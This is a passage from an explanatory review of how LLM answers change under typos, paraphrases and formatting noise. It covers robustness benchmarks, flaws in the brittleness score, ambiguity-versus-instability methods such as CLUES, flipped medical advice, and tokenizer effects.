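| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

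Each figure is for the most harmful change in its group, and that change varies from model to model. It would be easy to read the first column as the effect of typos, but for Claude Opus 4.5 the 6.5 points (6.49 before rounding) come from the runs of spaces. Here are the separate word-level drops for four of the models:

| Change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
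| Typos | 4.3 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Deleted stop words | 4.6 | 8.3 | 5.1 | 7.0 |
| Runs of spaces | 6.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| Merged words | 1.9 | 3.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Split words | 1.9 | 3.6 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| Spaces around punctuation | 0.2 | 3.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Typos lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by about 4.3 points on average over the six tests, and by only about 2% on MMLU. Even these drops came from heavy noise, since the default setting gives every word a 50% chance of a typo. The word-level group also included six changes that could produce a large drop, while the other groups included three each. Claude Opus 4.5's average drop over all six word-level changes was 3.2 points, half the figure in the main table.

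The differences between models are uncertain too. Romanou and colleagues resampled the six tests many times to see how much the averages depend on the choice of tests. The 95% interval for the word-level drop runs from 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5. These intervals are so wide that it is hard to say which of the two models is more robust.

Some of the largest drops probably come from replies the scoring software couldn't read, since it accepted only a letter inside a set answer tag. With worked examples in the prompt, quotation marks at both ends lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 33.1% to 10.7%, well below the 20% to 25% expected from guessing on most of these tests.

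An additional experiment with GSM8K raises similar doubts. Qwen3-32B scored only 65.1% on the original problems and 20.5% with padding, while Faghih and colleagues measured 94.2% for the same model on a large sample of the original GSM8K problems. The 29-point difference on unpadded problems suggests that the set-up was missing many right answers.

On HumanEval, a test in which models complete short programs, word-level changes cut Llama 3.3 70B's score from 47.6% to 1.8%. Models copied the damage into their programs, such as by splitting the variable name "number" into "numbe r", and the programs failed to run. That is a failure for a user who wants working code, but spacing is part of a program's content, so it is doubtful that such changes preserve its meaning.

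### Rankings, combined changes and reasoning

A single change altered the order of the six open models in 63% of cases. This comparison excluded the two commercial models. Most of the altered orders were probably still close to the original, because swapping two neighbors is enough to count as a change. Romanou and colleagues also report the rank correlation between the orders before and after each change. With six models, one swap of neighbors gives a correlation of 0.94. Without worked examples, the average correlation ranged from 0.91 for spaces around punctuation, which hardly affect the ranking, to 0.63 for line breaks at the ends of the prompt, which can change it considerably. Some models also had similar scores before any change. Llama 3.3 70B led Llama 3.1 70B by only 1.7 points in average accuracy, less than many of the drops in the tables.

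Real messages often contain several kinds of noise at once. Romanou and colleagues applied pairs of changes to MMLU questions and gave them to Qwen3-8B. The combined drops reached about 45%, far more than any single change caused, and the second change rarely undid any of the harm from the first. The order of the changes also mattered. For example, deleting stop words before merging words changes which words are joined. These results come from one fairly small model, and the worst pair is again an extreme case.

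Reasoning step by step slightly reduced the accuracy that Claude Opus 4.5 lost to typos, deleted stop words and extra spaces. Accuracy fell by 2.79 points without reasoning (from 92.0% to 89.2%) and by 2.38 points with it (from 93.0% to 90.6%), so reasoning cut the loss by about a seventh. These accuracies are much higher than the model's 78.6% average in the main experiment for two reasons. The analysis pooled all the questions, which gives the large MMLU test most of the weight, and it left out replies that the software could not read.

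GPT-5 also graded the written reasoning from 0 to 100. Its grades fell by about two points when the questions contained noise, and tended to be higher when the answers were right. Romanou and colleagues conclude that reasoning protects a model mainly when the noise has not damaged the reasoning. That is plausible, but GPT-5 was given the correct answer while grading. It may have marked some reasoning down for leading to the wrong option, despite instructions to ignore this.

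### How the brittleness score can mislead

The 15 changes explained roughly half of the variance in correctness for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. They explained more than half on MMLU and GPQA, while differences between questions explained more on the other four tests. A share of one half does not mean that the models switch between right and wrong answers on half of the questions, or that half of their errors come from wording.

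Variation between runs raises the score. The complete split has three parts:

$$V = V_{\text{item}} + V_{\text{wording}} + V_{\text{run}}$$

With one run per variant, as in Brittlebench, *V*<sub>prompt</sub> includes both the variance from wording and the variance between runs, so both count as brittleness. A second run of every variant would separate them. *V*<sub>run</sub> is half the share of prompts that one run gets right and the other gets wrong. If that share were 4% for the model in the opening example, *V*<sub>run</sub> would be 0.02, and the score for wording alone would fall from 0.375 to (0.094 − 0.02)/0.25, or about 0.30.

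A more serious problem is that the score is a ratio, which can rise because its denominator shrinks. Take two invented models, each tested on 100 questions in many variants:

| | Middling model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Right in every variant | 40 | 90 |
| Right in half of the variants | 20 | 10 |
| Wrong in every variant | 40 | 0 |
| Average accuracy | 50% | 95% |
| *V*<sub>item</sub> | 0.200 | 0.0225 |
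| *V*<sub>prompt</sub> | 0.050 | 0.025 |
| Brittleness score | 0.20 | 0.53 |

The strong model has half as many unstable questions, yet its brittleness score is more than twice as high. It gets nearly every question right, so the questions differ little in difficulty for it, and the few flips make up most of the remaining variance.

Real models show a similar pattern. On GSM8K, Faghih and colleagues found that when a problem was worded in two randomly chosen ways, GPT-3.5 got one right and the other wrong 16% of the time, compared with 8% for GPT-4.1. *V*<sub>prompt</sub> is half of each rate, or 0.08 and 0.04. Average accuracies of 77.3% and 89.7% imply total variances of about 0.175 and 0.092, which gives brittleness scores of 0.46 and 0.43. By this measure the two models are about equally brittle, although GPT-3.5 is twice as likely to get one wording right and the other wrong.

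Romanou and colleagues offer much the same explanation for the high shares on MMLU and GPQA. Many models now have similar knowledge of these subjects, so few questions still separate them and robustness accounts for more of the difference between them. This fits MMLU well, but GPQA's questions are very hard, and weaker models may have a high share there because they know too little. A model that guesses at random is about equally likely to get each question right, so *V*<sub>item</sub> is close to zero and the score is close to 1.

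The score also depends on the number of variants. With only four, luck makes some of the guesser's questions look easier than others, and its score averages about 0.75 instead of 1. If the variants are a random sample of possible wordings, the correction is to multiply *V*<sub>prompt</sub> by *J*/(*J* − 1), where *J* is the number of variants, and subtract the increase from *V*<sub>item</sub>. Harsher changes also raise the score. Two models' scores are therefore comparable only if both answered the same questions in the same variants. The score misses every switch from one wrong answer to another, because it uses only whether each answer is right or wrong.

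### Steady averages and unsteady answers

In the paraphrase study by Faghih and colleagues, which covered 13 models and four tests, rewording usually changed average accuracy by less than 5 points, and never by more than 7.3. But the majority result across all wordings of a question differed from the result on the original wording for up to 23% of questions, and up to 47% of paraphrase sets contained conflicting results.

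The most striking case is Qwen3-1.7B on TruthfulQA. Its accuracy was 16.9% both with the original wording and by majority result, so the accuracy drop was zero. Yet the two results differed on 23.1% of the questions.

On SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, a reply could also count as not attempted, so not every conflict is between a right and a wrong answer. On SimpleQA, Qwen3-1.7B received conflicting verdicts on 47.2% of the questions, but it answered at least one wording correctly for only 2.4%. Nearly all of its conflicts were therefore between answering wrongly and not answering. A user may well care about that difference, but it is weak evidence of how reliably the model retrieves facts it has learned.

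Best-case and strict accuracy show how much success depends on the wording. These are the results for TruthfulQA:

| Model | Original wording | Average of all wordings | Best case | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52.3% | 51.0% | 69.0% | 29.8% |
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 55.8% | 72.2% | 40.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3% | 73.7% | 85.7% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 35.7% | 38.6% | 63.0% | 16.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.2% | 61.3% | 75.5% | 44.1% |
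| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 81.8% | 80.3% | 87.6% | 69.8% |

GPT-4o leads GPT-3.5 by about 4 points on the original wording but by 10 points in strict accuracy, so the usual measure misses most of the difference between them. Reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's strict accuracy by nearly 26 points. Some of that gain may come from the choice of questions, since the figures with reasoning cover 275 questions and the figures without it cover 388.

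The published numbers are not fully consistent. If GPT-3.5 answered 69.0% of questions correctly in at least one wording and 29.8% correctly in all wordings, then at least 39.2% must have had conflicting results, but the reported share is 30.8%. The shares of conflicting results may therefore be too low, and the maximum of 47% is best treated as approximate.

Faghih and colleagues treat best-case accuracy as an estimate of the knowledge stored in a model that it cannot always retrieve. They argue that a model is very unlikely to produce a correct free-form answer by chance. This argument is convincing for a question about an obscure date, but less so for TruthfulQA, where many questions ask whether a popular belief is true and a model can answer correctly with little knowledge.

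Adding variants raises best-case accuracy and lowers strict accuracy, even if the model stays the same. If a model has a 90% chance of answering each variant of every question correctly, independently of the other variants, its strict accuracy is 66% with four variants (0.9<sup>4</sup>) and 39% with nine. Strict accuracy is therefore almost meaningless unless the number of variants is reported with it.

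### Consistency on easy questions

The strongest models of 2026 also lose points when a test requires consistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) contains 544 text and image prompts that most people should find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam. The prompts form families of four closely related tasks. To pass a family, a model has to succeed consistently across the tasks and across repeated tries.

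The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try and succeeded at least once in every family. But they succeeded consistently in only 85.8% of families on average, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

For the best models, much of the fall from about 97% to 86% occurs because a family has four prompts, so passing it takes at least four right answers. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get four in a row right 89% of the time (0.97<sup>4</sup>). The lower score is still a problem for anyone who needs four right answers in a row, but it does not show that the models are especially sensitive to small changes in a task.

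The test is a limited measure of brittleness. The tasks in a family are closely related but need not have the same meaning, so a failure on one of them may be an ordinary mistake rather than a flip. Kelly and colleagues also built each family around a question that at least one of five models had got wrong, which makes failures more common than on easy questions in general. Most of the errors also have little to do with text, since visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

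### Which measure to report

The right measure depends on the decision that the result will inform.

| Question | Measure | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| How much accuracy do careless typists lose? | Accuracy drop for realistic typos | Original accuracy and the score from guessing |
| Would another wording have given a different result? | Flip rate | Flip rate between two identical runs |
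| Can software rely on the answers without a person checking them? | Strict accuracy | Number of variants |
| Can the model find the answer at all? | Best-case accuracy | Number of variants and the chance of a lucky guess |
| Does a ranking depend on the format of the prompt? | Range and rank correlation | Gaps between neighboring models |
| Does a test measure knowledge or robustness to wording? | Brittleness score | *V*<sub>item</sub>, *V*<sub>prompt</sub> and the number of runs |

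A company choosing a model for a chatbot will usually learn most from the accuracy drop, because its users' messages vary and it may be able to tolerate an occasional error. Strict accuracy is more useful for software that pays invoices, since the same invoice may arrive in many layouts and a single failure can be expensive. The brittleness score is more useful for studying tests than for choosing models.

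A tester who can report only two numbers should report average accuracy and strict accuracy. Together they show how often the model is right and how often it stays right under every change of wording. Publishing the full table of 1s and 0s as well takes little effort and lets anyone calculate the other measures.

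## Separating ambiguity from harmful instability

A model can give two different answers to the same question without making a mistake. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Who voiced the snake in The Jungle Book?", which has two right answers, Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. "How many lines are there in a sonnet?" has only one right answer, so a model that says 14 on one run and 12 on the next has made a mistake, but a flip rate counts that change the same as a switch between Holloway and Johansson.

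The remedies differ as well. With the first question, the model should ask which film the user means or give both answers. With the second, the user has nothing to clarify, so the remedy is a better model or a person to check the answer. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) adds a third kind of question, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." It has one reading and two right answers, so varied replies do no harm. A test that counts changed answers should leave such questions out.

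### Human disagreement as evidence

The best evidence that a question is ambiguous is that people read it in different ways. Researchers call the spread of people's answers human label variation. Most research on it uses the three-way entailment task from Kohli's study of LLM judges. Nie and colleagues made the variation measurable in 2020 by releasing ChaosNLI, which has 100 labels for each pair of sentences.

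*How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (Choi, 2026) analyzes 3,113 of these pairs. In one, the first sentence is "Tourist Information offices can be very helpful" and the second says that some of them are very unhelpful. Of the 100 people, 25 thought the second sentence followed from the first, 26 thought it contradicted the first, and 49 chose neither. Their disagreement is understandable because "can be" may hint that some offices are no help, or may simply praise them.

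ChaosNLI includes only pairs on which three of five earlier annotators had agreed, so it cannot show how often people disagree in general. Choi also tested whether words such as "not", "most" and "only" explain the disagreement. These words accounted for only a few percent of the variation in disagreement across pairs, so a tester can't find ambiguous items by searching for them.

Some disagreement between annotators comes from carelessness. VariErr, a 2024 dataset by Weber-Genzel and colleagues, separates such mistakes from real differences of judgment for 500 of the ChaosNLI pairs. Annotators explained each label when they gave it, and the individual labels were then checked in a second round. The explanations help because they show whether an annotator overlooked a word such as "not" or relied on a sensible reading of a phrase such as "can be".

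People who disagree about a label are often confident in their answers. For *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) had five people label 225 pairs of sentences, explain each label, and rate their confidence from 1 to 6. Average confidence was 5.39 when all five agreed and still 4.67 when they split three to two, which fits different readings of the sentences better than guessing. The same people then judged each pair again with a photograph in place of the first sentence. Although the photograph gave more detail, disagreement grew for 85 pairs and shrank for 63. In 157 of the 850 cases where a person's two explanations were compared, the person kept the label but changed the reason, so people can agree on a label for different reasons.

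Five people are too few to rule out a second reading. For one ChaosNLI pair, 80 of 100 people chose the same label. Five people picked at random would all choose that label about a third of the time (0.8<sup>5</sup> = 0.33), and the tester would then mistake the pair for an unambiguous one.

People may also disagree on a factual question because some of them don't know the answer, so it is better to ask them what they think the question means. Someone who doesn't know who voiced the snake can still say which film they think the question refers to.

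### Splitting the spread of answers

A tester can separate ambiguity from instability by writing each reading of an ambiguous question as a clear question, such as "Who voiced the snake in the 1967 film?", and then asking the model each one several times.

Entropy measures how spread out the answers are. If answer *k* has probability *p<sub>k</sub>*, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

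It is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and 1 if it divides its replies evenly between two. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, describe how to split the total:

$$\underbrace{H(\text{answer})}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{H(\text{answer}) - \sum_i q_i\, H(\text{answer} \mid i)}_{\text{explained by the reading}} + \underbrace{\sum_i q_i\, H(\text{answer} \mid i)}_{\text{left within a reading}}$$

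Here *q<sub>i</sub>* is the probability of reading *i*, and *H*(answer | *i*) is the entropy of the answers when the model is told to use that reading. The total comes from pooling the answers across all readings, weighted by *q<sub>i</sub>*. The brittleness score uses a similar split, with questions in place of readings.

The table applies the formula to three imaginary models. Both films are equally likely.

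| | Answers for the 1967 film | Answers for the 2016 film | Total | Explained by the reading | Left within a reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ambiguity | Holloway 100% | Johansson 100% | 1 bit | 1 | 0 |
| All instability | Holloway 50%, Johansson 50% | Holloway 50%, Johansson 50% | 1 bit | 0 | 1 |
| Mixed | Holloway 90%, Johansson 10% | Johansson 90%, Holloway 10% | 1 bit | 0.53 | 0.47 |

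In the mixed case, the entropy within each reading is −0.9 log<sub>2</sub> 0.9 − 0.1 log<sub>2</sub> 0.1 = 0.14 + 0.33 = 0.47 bits, so the difference between readings accounts for the remaining 0.53 bits. Someone who asked these models only the original question would see the same even split between Holloway and Johansson from each, and could not tell the models apart.

The formula measures the spread of the answers, not whether they are right. A model that always confused the two actors would get the same scores as the first model in the table. Reliable scores also require enough samples. With three answers per reading, the mixed model would give the same answer all three times in 73% of cases (0.9<sup>3</sup> + 0.1<sup>3</sup>) and look perfectly stable for that reading.

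### How CLUES works

Calculating ordinary entropy requires judging any two answers as either the same or different, but answers can be partly alike. In *Disentangling Ambiguity from Instability in Large Language Models*, Ziletti and D'Ambrosi (2026) propose CLUES, a method that uses degrees of similarity instead. They work at the drug company Bayer and wanted to let researchers search medical records by asking questions in plain English, which a model translates into the database language SQL. In "How many patients over 18 have atopic dermatitis?", "over 18" could mean the patients' age now or their age at diagnosis, and each reading needs a different query.

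CLUES starts with the same two stages. The model lists the readings, then writes several queries for each. Software runs the queries, and the model turns the results into sentences. With three readings and three answers to each, that makes 12 texts, which become the points of a graph. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rates the similarity of every two readings and every two answers from 0 to 1, and these ratings become the strengths of the links. Each answer also has a link of strength 1 to the reading it came from. A matrix holds all the links:

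$$W = \begin{pmatrix} W_{II} & W_{IR} \\ W_{RI} & W_{RR} \end{pmatrix}$$

The block *W<sub>II</sub>* contains the similarities between readings, *W<sub>RR</sub>* those between answers, and the other two record which answer came from which reading.

The method calculates a graph's entropy by modeling heat spreading along its links. Strongly linked points soon reach the same temperature and count almost as one, so a graph of near-identical texts has an entropy close to zero. Weakly linked points remain distinct and raise the entropy. The ambiguity score is the entropy of the readings alone.

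The obvious instability score, the entropy of the whole graph minus that of the readings, was negative in 37% to 60% of cases, depending on the test, and a negative amount of instability has no meaning. With ordinary entropy, this subtraction gives the uncertainty that remains once the reading is known, which can never be negative. Graph entropy behaves differently because the full graph has more points than the graph of readings and heat spreads through each separately, so the graph of readings can have the higher entropy.

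Ziletti and D'Ambrosi therefore remove the influence of the readings before they compute the entropy, using a tool from linear algebra called the Schur complement:

$$S = W_{RR} - W_{RI}\,(W_{II} + \epsilon I)^{-1}\,W_{IR}$$

where *ε* is a small number (0.001) that makes sure the inverse exists. A comparison may help. Among schoolchildren, taller pupils read better, mainly because they are older. A statistician who subtracts the part of the link that age explains is left with whatever connection height and reading have of their own. For normally distributed quantities, the Schur complement does exactly this. In CLUES, it starts with the similarities between answers and subtracts the part that the readings explain. Negative components can still appear in what is left, so the method sets them to zero before computing the entropy, which guarantees a score of at least zero.

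Each score is then high if it is above the median and low otherwise. This gives four groups, or regimes, each with its own remedy. The last column of the table shows how often the answers were wrong in a test that imitated everyday use.

| Ambiguity | Instability | Remedy | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Answer automatically | 8 of 542 (1.5%) |
| High | Low | Ask the user to clarify | 18 of 548 (3.3%) |
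| Low | High | Have a person review the output | 21 of 550 (3.8%) |
| High | High | Clarify and review | 48 of 540 (8.9%) |

### How well CLUES predicts errors

Ziletti and D'Ambrosi first tried the method on 300 ambiguous questions from each of two datasets, AmbigQA and SituatedQA, which list the questions' possible readings and the right answers for each. Five models answered each reading three times. A question counted as a failure if fewer than 80% of the answers were right for the reading that produced them.

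Prediction was measured by AUROC, the probability that a failed question gets a higher score than a successful one. Guessing gives 0.5. Compared with the entropy of the answers alone, the instability score raised average AUROC from 0.550 to 0.627 on AmbigQA and from 0.567 to 0.641 on SituatedQA. Results varied widely between models. Kimi K2 reached 0.770 on AmbigQA and 0.752 on SituatedQA, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed near chance at 0.533 and 0.495, and Qwen3 did little better at 0.506 and 0.561.

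The gain was larger on 109 questions about medical records with known readings, where AUROC rose from 0.600 to 0.762. The instability score beat answer entropy in 17 of 20 combinations of model and temperature, and all three exceptions involved Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini's errors seem to have been consistent, and measures of spread cannot detect a mistake that a model repeats every time.

The everyday test was harder because the software had to generate the possible interpretations itself. The models answered correctly 95.6% of the time, making 95 errors in 2,180 answers. Queries with both high ambiguity and high instability made up 25% of the total but accounted for 51% of the errors. A reviewer checking that group would find one error in about 11 answers, compared with one in 23 when checking at random.

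But the instability score predicted errors no better than answer entropy in this test (0.648 against 0.687, a difference that could be chance). Reviewing the quarter of queries with the highest answer entropy might therefore catch as many errors. The stronger argument for CLUES is that it adds information to answer entropy. Among 712 queries with both high ambiguity and high answer entropy, the error rate was 9.2% where instability was high and 4.3% where it was low. A separate experiment would have to test whether clarification prevents the errors in the ambiguous groups.

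### Objections to the two-stage account

Several papers from 2026 question whether a model's answers can reveal ambiguity. Goloburda and colleagues took 539 clear questions and removed a key detail from each, so that nobody could answer without asking what was meant. The five models they tested, none of them a reasoning model, almost never asked. They chose one reading and answered with apparent confidence. Uncertainty measures gave lower values on these questions than on clear questions the models got wrong. The measures also became worse at separating good replies from bad ones. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 a random one, the best of 16 methods scored 0.644 on clear questions and 0.453 when the set included ambiguous ones.

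This is a serious problem for anyone who just repeats the original question and measures how much the answers vary, but less so for CLUES, which makes the model list possible readings of the question before it answers. Tang and colleagues cite work by Su and Cardie, who found that models often recognize an ambiguous question when asked about it directly, yet answer it in normal use without mentioning the ambiguity.

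A large spread in a model's answers can also mislead. The answer to "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" is 256, or 21 if you count only the levels before the difficulty stops rising. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) describes a program that used the spread of a model's answers to predict a 73.8% chance of error on this question. When the program also used the estimated ambiguity, its prediction fell to almost zero. More generally, uncertainty was a good sign of error on clear questions but a weak one on ambiguous questions. Detecting ambiguity is still hard. The program gave a 53% probability of ambiguity for the Pac-Man question and 44% for a question about the number of lines in a sonnet, which hardly distinguishes them.

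Nahum and colleagues argue that a model's answers are a poor guide to a question's possible readings because they also depend on what the model knows. Suppose a model has no knowledge of the 1967 film and answers "Scarlett Johansson" to both clear versions of the Jungle Book question. Every entropy in the formula is then zero, although the question is still ambiguous. The opposite error occurs when a model gives different answers to two clarifications that mean the same thing. The formula counts that difference as ambiguity, although it is syntactic brittleness.

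One solution is to leave the answers out of the calculation. A model lists clarifications, groups those with the same meaning, and computes the entropy of the groups. Averaged over three tests, this method detected ambiguous inputs with an AUROC of 0.633, compared with 0.609 for the best method that used answers, and needed between a twenty-sixth and a quarter of the output tokens. The gain is small, and an AUROC of 0.633 is still poor. CLUES already computes its ambiguity score from the readings alone, so the criticism of using answers applies mainly to the entropy formula that includes them. Neither method works if the model fails to generate a reading.

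Tang and colleagues make ambiguity depend on the model as well as the question. They call the range of right answers that a question allows its world ambiguity, and the range that a particular model can give its model ambiguity. To estimate model ambiguity, they have the model list plausible answers and write a clarified question for each. They then ask the model each clarified question several times and keep the answers it reliably repeats. If no answer remains, the model should decline to answer; if one remains, it should give that answer; and if several remain, it should ask the user to clarify. This method was the best at recovering the known answers in 7 of 12 combinations of model and test.

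The distinction is useful, because a model with no information about a film can't offer it as an option. But the rule for a single surviving answer is risky, because a model with information about only the 2016 film would reply "Scarlett Johansson" to someone thinking of the 1967 one. Naming the assumed interpretation in the reply would be safer ("In the 2016 film, it was Scarlett Johansson"). A brittleness test has to judge ambiguity by the question alone, because otherwise gaps in a model's knowledge could excuse its flips.

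### When a flip is harmful

Most flips do little damage. Those worth preventing meet three conditions:

1. People agree on what the message means, in both its original and its changed form. Otherwise the flip may reflect a second reading, perhaps one that the typo itself created.
2. The change produces more flips than a repeat of the unchanged message does. Flips from ordinary run-to-run variation can hurt someone just as badly, but correcting the spelling would not prevent them.
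3. The new answer leads somebody to act differently, and the action has a cost.

The second condition applies to rates, not to single flips. The third depends on the direction of the change. If advice switches from "rest at home" to "see a doctor", the likely result is an unnecessary appointment, but the opposite switch could lead to a death.

### Mistyped and restyled messages from patients

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues at MIT (2025) tested the second and third conditions on medical advice. Their paper, *The Medium is the Message*, used 61 questions from cancer patients, with case summaries written by GPT-4, and 147 health questions from Reddit. The researchers changed each message in nine ways and gave the versions to GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and the medical model Palmyra-Med. A smaller language model then recorded whether each reply told the patient to manage at home, see a clinician,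 or get a test or other resource.

The models ran at temperature 0.7, so Gourabathina and colleagues also reran the original messages and subtracted the changes between those runs. The table shows the remaining change in advice on managing at home, in percentage points. The last column counts patients whom the model switched to self-care even though clinicians had judged that they needed more care.

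| Change to the message | Advice changed | Wrongly switched to self-care |
|---|---|---|
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lowercase | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.9 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.1 |
| Hesitant wording | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Colorful wording | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.3 |

Typos changed the advice slightly more often than lowercase letters did but caused fewer than half as many dangerous errors, so the number of changes alone is a poor guide to harm. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide, since it stayed about the same. With extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men.

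Some of the changes may alter the meaning. The colorful versions add words such as "really" and "very", and the hesitant ones add "maybe" and "possibly". A patient who says they are "possibly" short of breath gives a doctor different information from one who says they are "very" short of breath. The results for typos, spaces and capital letters are better evidence of brittleness.

In a second experiment, the same models diagnosed 1,333 written cases, with and without seven of the changes. Typos lowered accuracy by 7.0 points when the models read each case as a single text and by 6.5 when they learned the facts through a conversation. The average loss over all seven changes was nearly the same in both settings (7.5 and 7.6 points), although Gourabathina and colleagues conclude that conversation makes the problem worse. The losses were also oddly similar across the changes, between 5 and 9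 points for everything from capital letters to a swapped gender, so something common to all the altered runs may have contributed.

The evidence is weakest on the first condition, that people agree. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same team, compared models with people. In it, 36 medical students answered the same three questions about 800 texts, with three students per text. Nobody saw two versions of the same case. The students often disagreed even about unchanged cases, with a Fleiss' kappa between 0.2 and 0.4, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For many of these patients, there may therefore be no single right answer about whether to stay at home, and when a model's answer changes, the case may be a close call.

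The follow-up reports that changes in gender and style affected the models more than the students. It bases this on mutual information, which measures how well the decision on the original text predicts the decision on the changed one. This measure is unfair to the models because they almost never recommended self-care. A model that recommends self-care to 2% of patients cannot score above 0.14 bits, however stable it is, while a person who recommends it to half of them can reach 1 bit. A model that never recommended self-care would score zero, even though its advice never changed.

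Changing the format had the opposite effect. GPT-4 turned written cases into conversations between a doctor and a patient, and then into summaries. The students recommended self-care over 30% more often after reading the summaries than after reading the original cases, while the models' advice hardly changed on average. One explanation in the paper is that the conversion hid or dropped clinical details. If so, the students responded sensibly to missing information, and the summaries do not count as a meaning-preserving change. The follow-up did not include typos, so the 7.0-point figure still has no human baseline.

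*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) rewrites questions from the medical test MedMCQA using synonyms and different sentence structures. Alkaeed reports that models tend to cope with synonyms but often fail when the sentence order changes. In one example, a patient has signs of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. When the vocabulary changed, the model still made the right diagnosis but ignored the required reply format. When the sentence structure changed, it diagnosed fluid in the lungs. Only the second reply would mislead a doctor, although the first could break software that expects a certain format.

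This paper is weaker evidence of harm than the MIT study. Its models, such as GPT-3.5 and BioBERT, are old, and it selects synonyms by a computed similarity score, which can change the meaning. For example, it replaces "auscultation" (listening to the body) with "stethoscope" (the instrument). The most alarming results, such as wrong dosages, come from prompts designed to mislead the model, which is a different danger from a patient's spelling mistakes.

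### Estimating the harm

A clinic that wants to know whether typos matter in its own messages can multiply a few rates. Suppose it receives 10,000 messages, 20% of them contain typos, typos flip the advice in 3% of those beyond ordinary variation, and a quarter of the flips are unsafe:

$$10{,}000 \times 0.20 \times 0.03 \times 0.25 = 15$$

So the clinic should expect about 15 unsafe changes of advice among 60 flips. Even if all the rates are right, the actual number could easily be anywhere from 8 to 23.

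The one-quarter share comes from the MIT results for typos, where 1.8 is about a quarter of 7.0. The figure is rough because only some of the cases had a clinician's verdict, so the two rates cover different sets of patients. For lowercase messages, the same calculation gives about three-quarters. The 3% is an assumption, and the clinic should replace it with a rate from its own tests of the model it uses. At the MIT study's rate of 7%, the estimate would be 35 instead of 15.

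The estimate also treats all unsafe changes as equally bad. A better one would weight each kind of flip by the harm it causes, so that one missed heart attack could outweigh dozens of needless appointments. It would also include the work needed to prevent unsafe changes. If CLUES worked as well on these messages as it did on database queries, staff would have to review 2,500 of the 10,000 to catch about 8 of the 15 unsafe changes, or more than 300 reviews for each one.

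## Finding the cause inside the model and reducing it

Checking more than 300 messages to catch one unsafe change is inefficient. Preventing the change would be better, and knowing what goes wrong inside the model helps with that. Researchers can record the numbers a model computes and look for patterns, such as a part that becomes more active when a word contains a typo. This correlation is only a clue, because the active part may not influence the answer. Researchers can get stronger evidence by intervening, which means altering some of the numbers partway through the computation. If the answer changes, those numbers helped to produce it.

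### How one letter breaks up a word

Typos first cause trouble in the tokenizer. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) give the example of "young", which is a single token. With one extra letter, "youneg" becomes two common tokens, "you" and "neg", neither of which has anything to do with age. What the model learned about "young" in training is attached to a token that is no longer in the text.

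Misspelling a word can change the tokens a model receives, and how much they change depends on the tokenizer. According to *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026), GPT-4's tokenizer uses 19 different tokens for a handful of variants of "strawberry", including misspellings and versions broken across two lines. A model has to learn that all these sequences refer to the same fruit. *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenizers, found that tokenizers that keep whole words as single tokens tend to be more vulnerable to typos such as "doctro". Tokenizers that use smaller pieces split the misspelled word more like the original.

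A typo changes both a word's letters and how the tokenizer splits it, and the split alone may do little harm. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) found that models generally do better when the tokenizer splits none of the words in the input. But tokenizers mostly split rare words, and texts with rare words may be harder anyway. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) avoided this problem by splitting correctly spelled text in unusual ways, even into single characters, and found that models can handle such splits.

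### How early layers rebuild the word

A model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention copies information only from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. When a word is split into several tokens, the last one is therefore the first place where the model can combine information from all of them.

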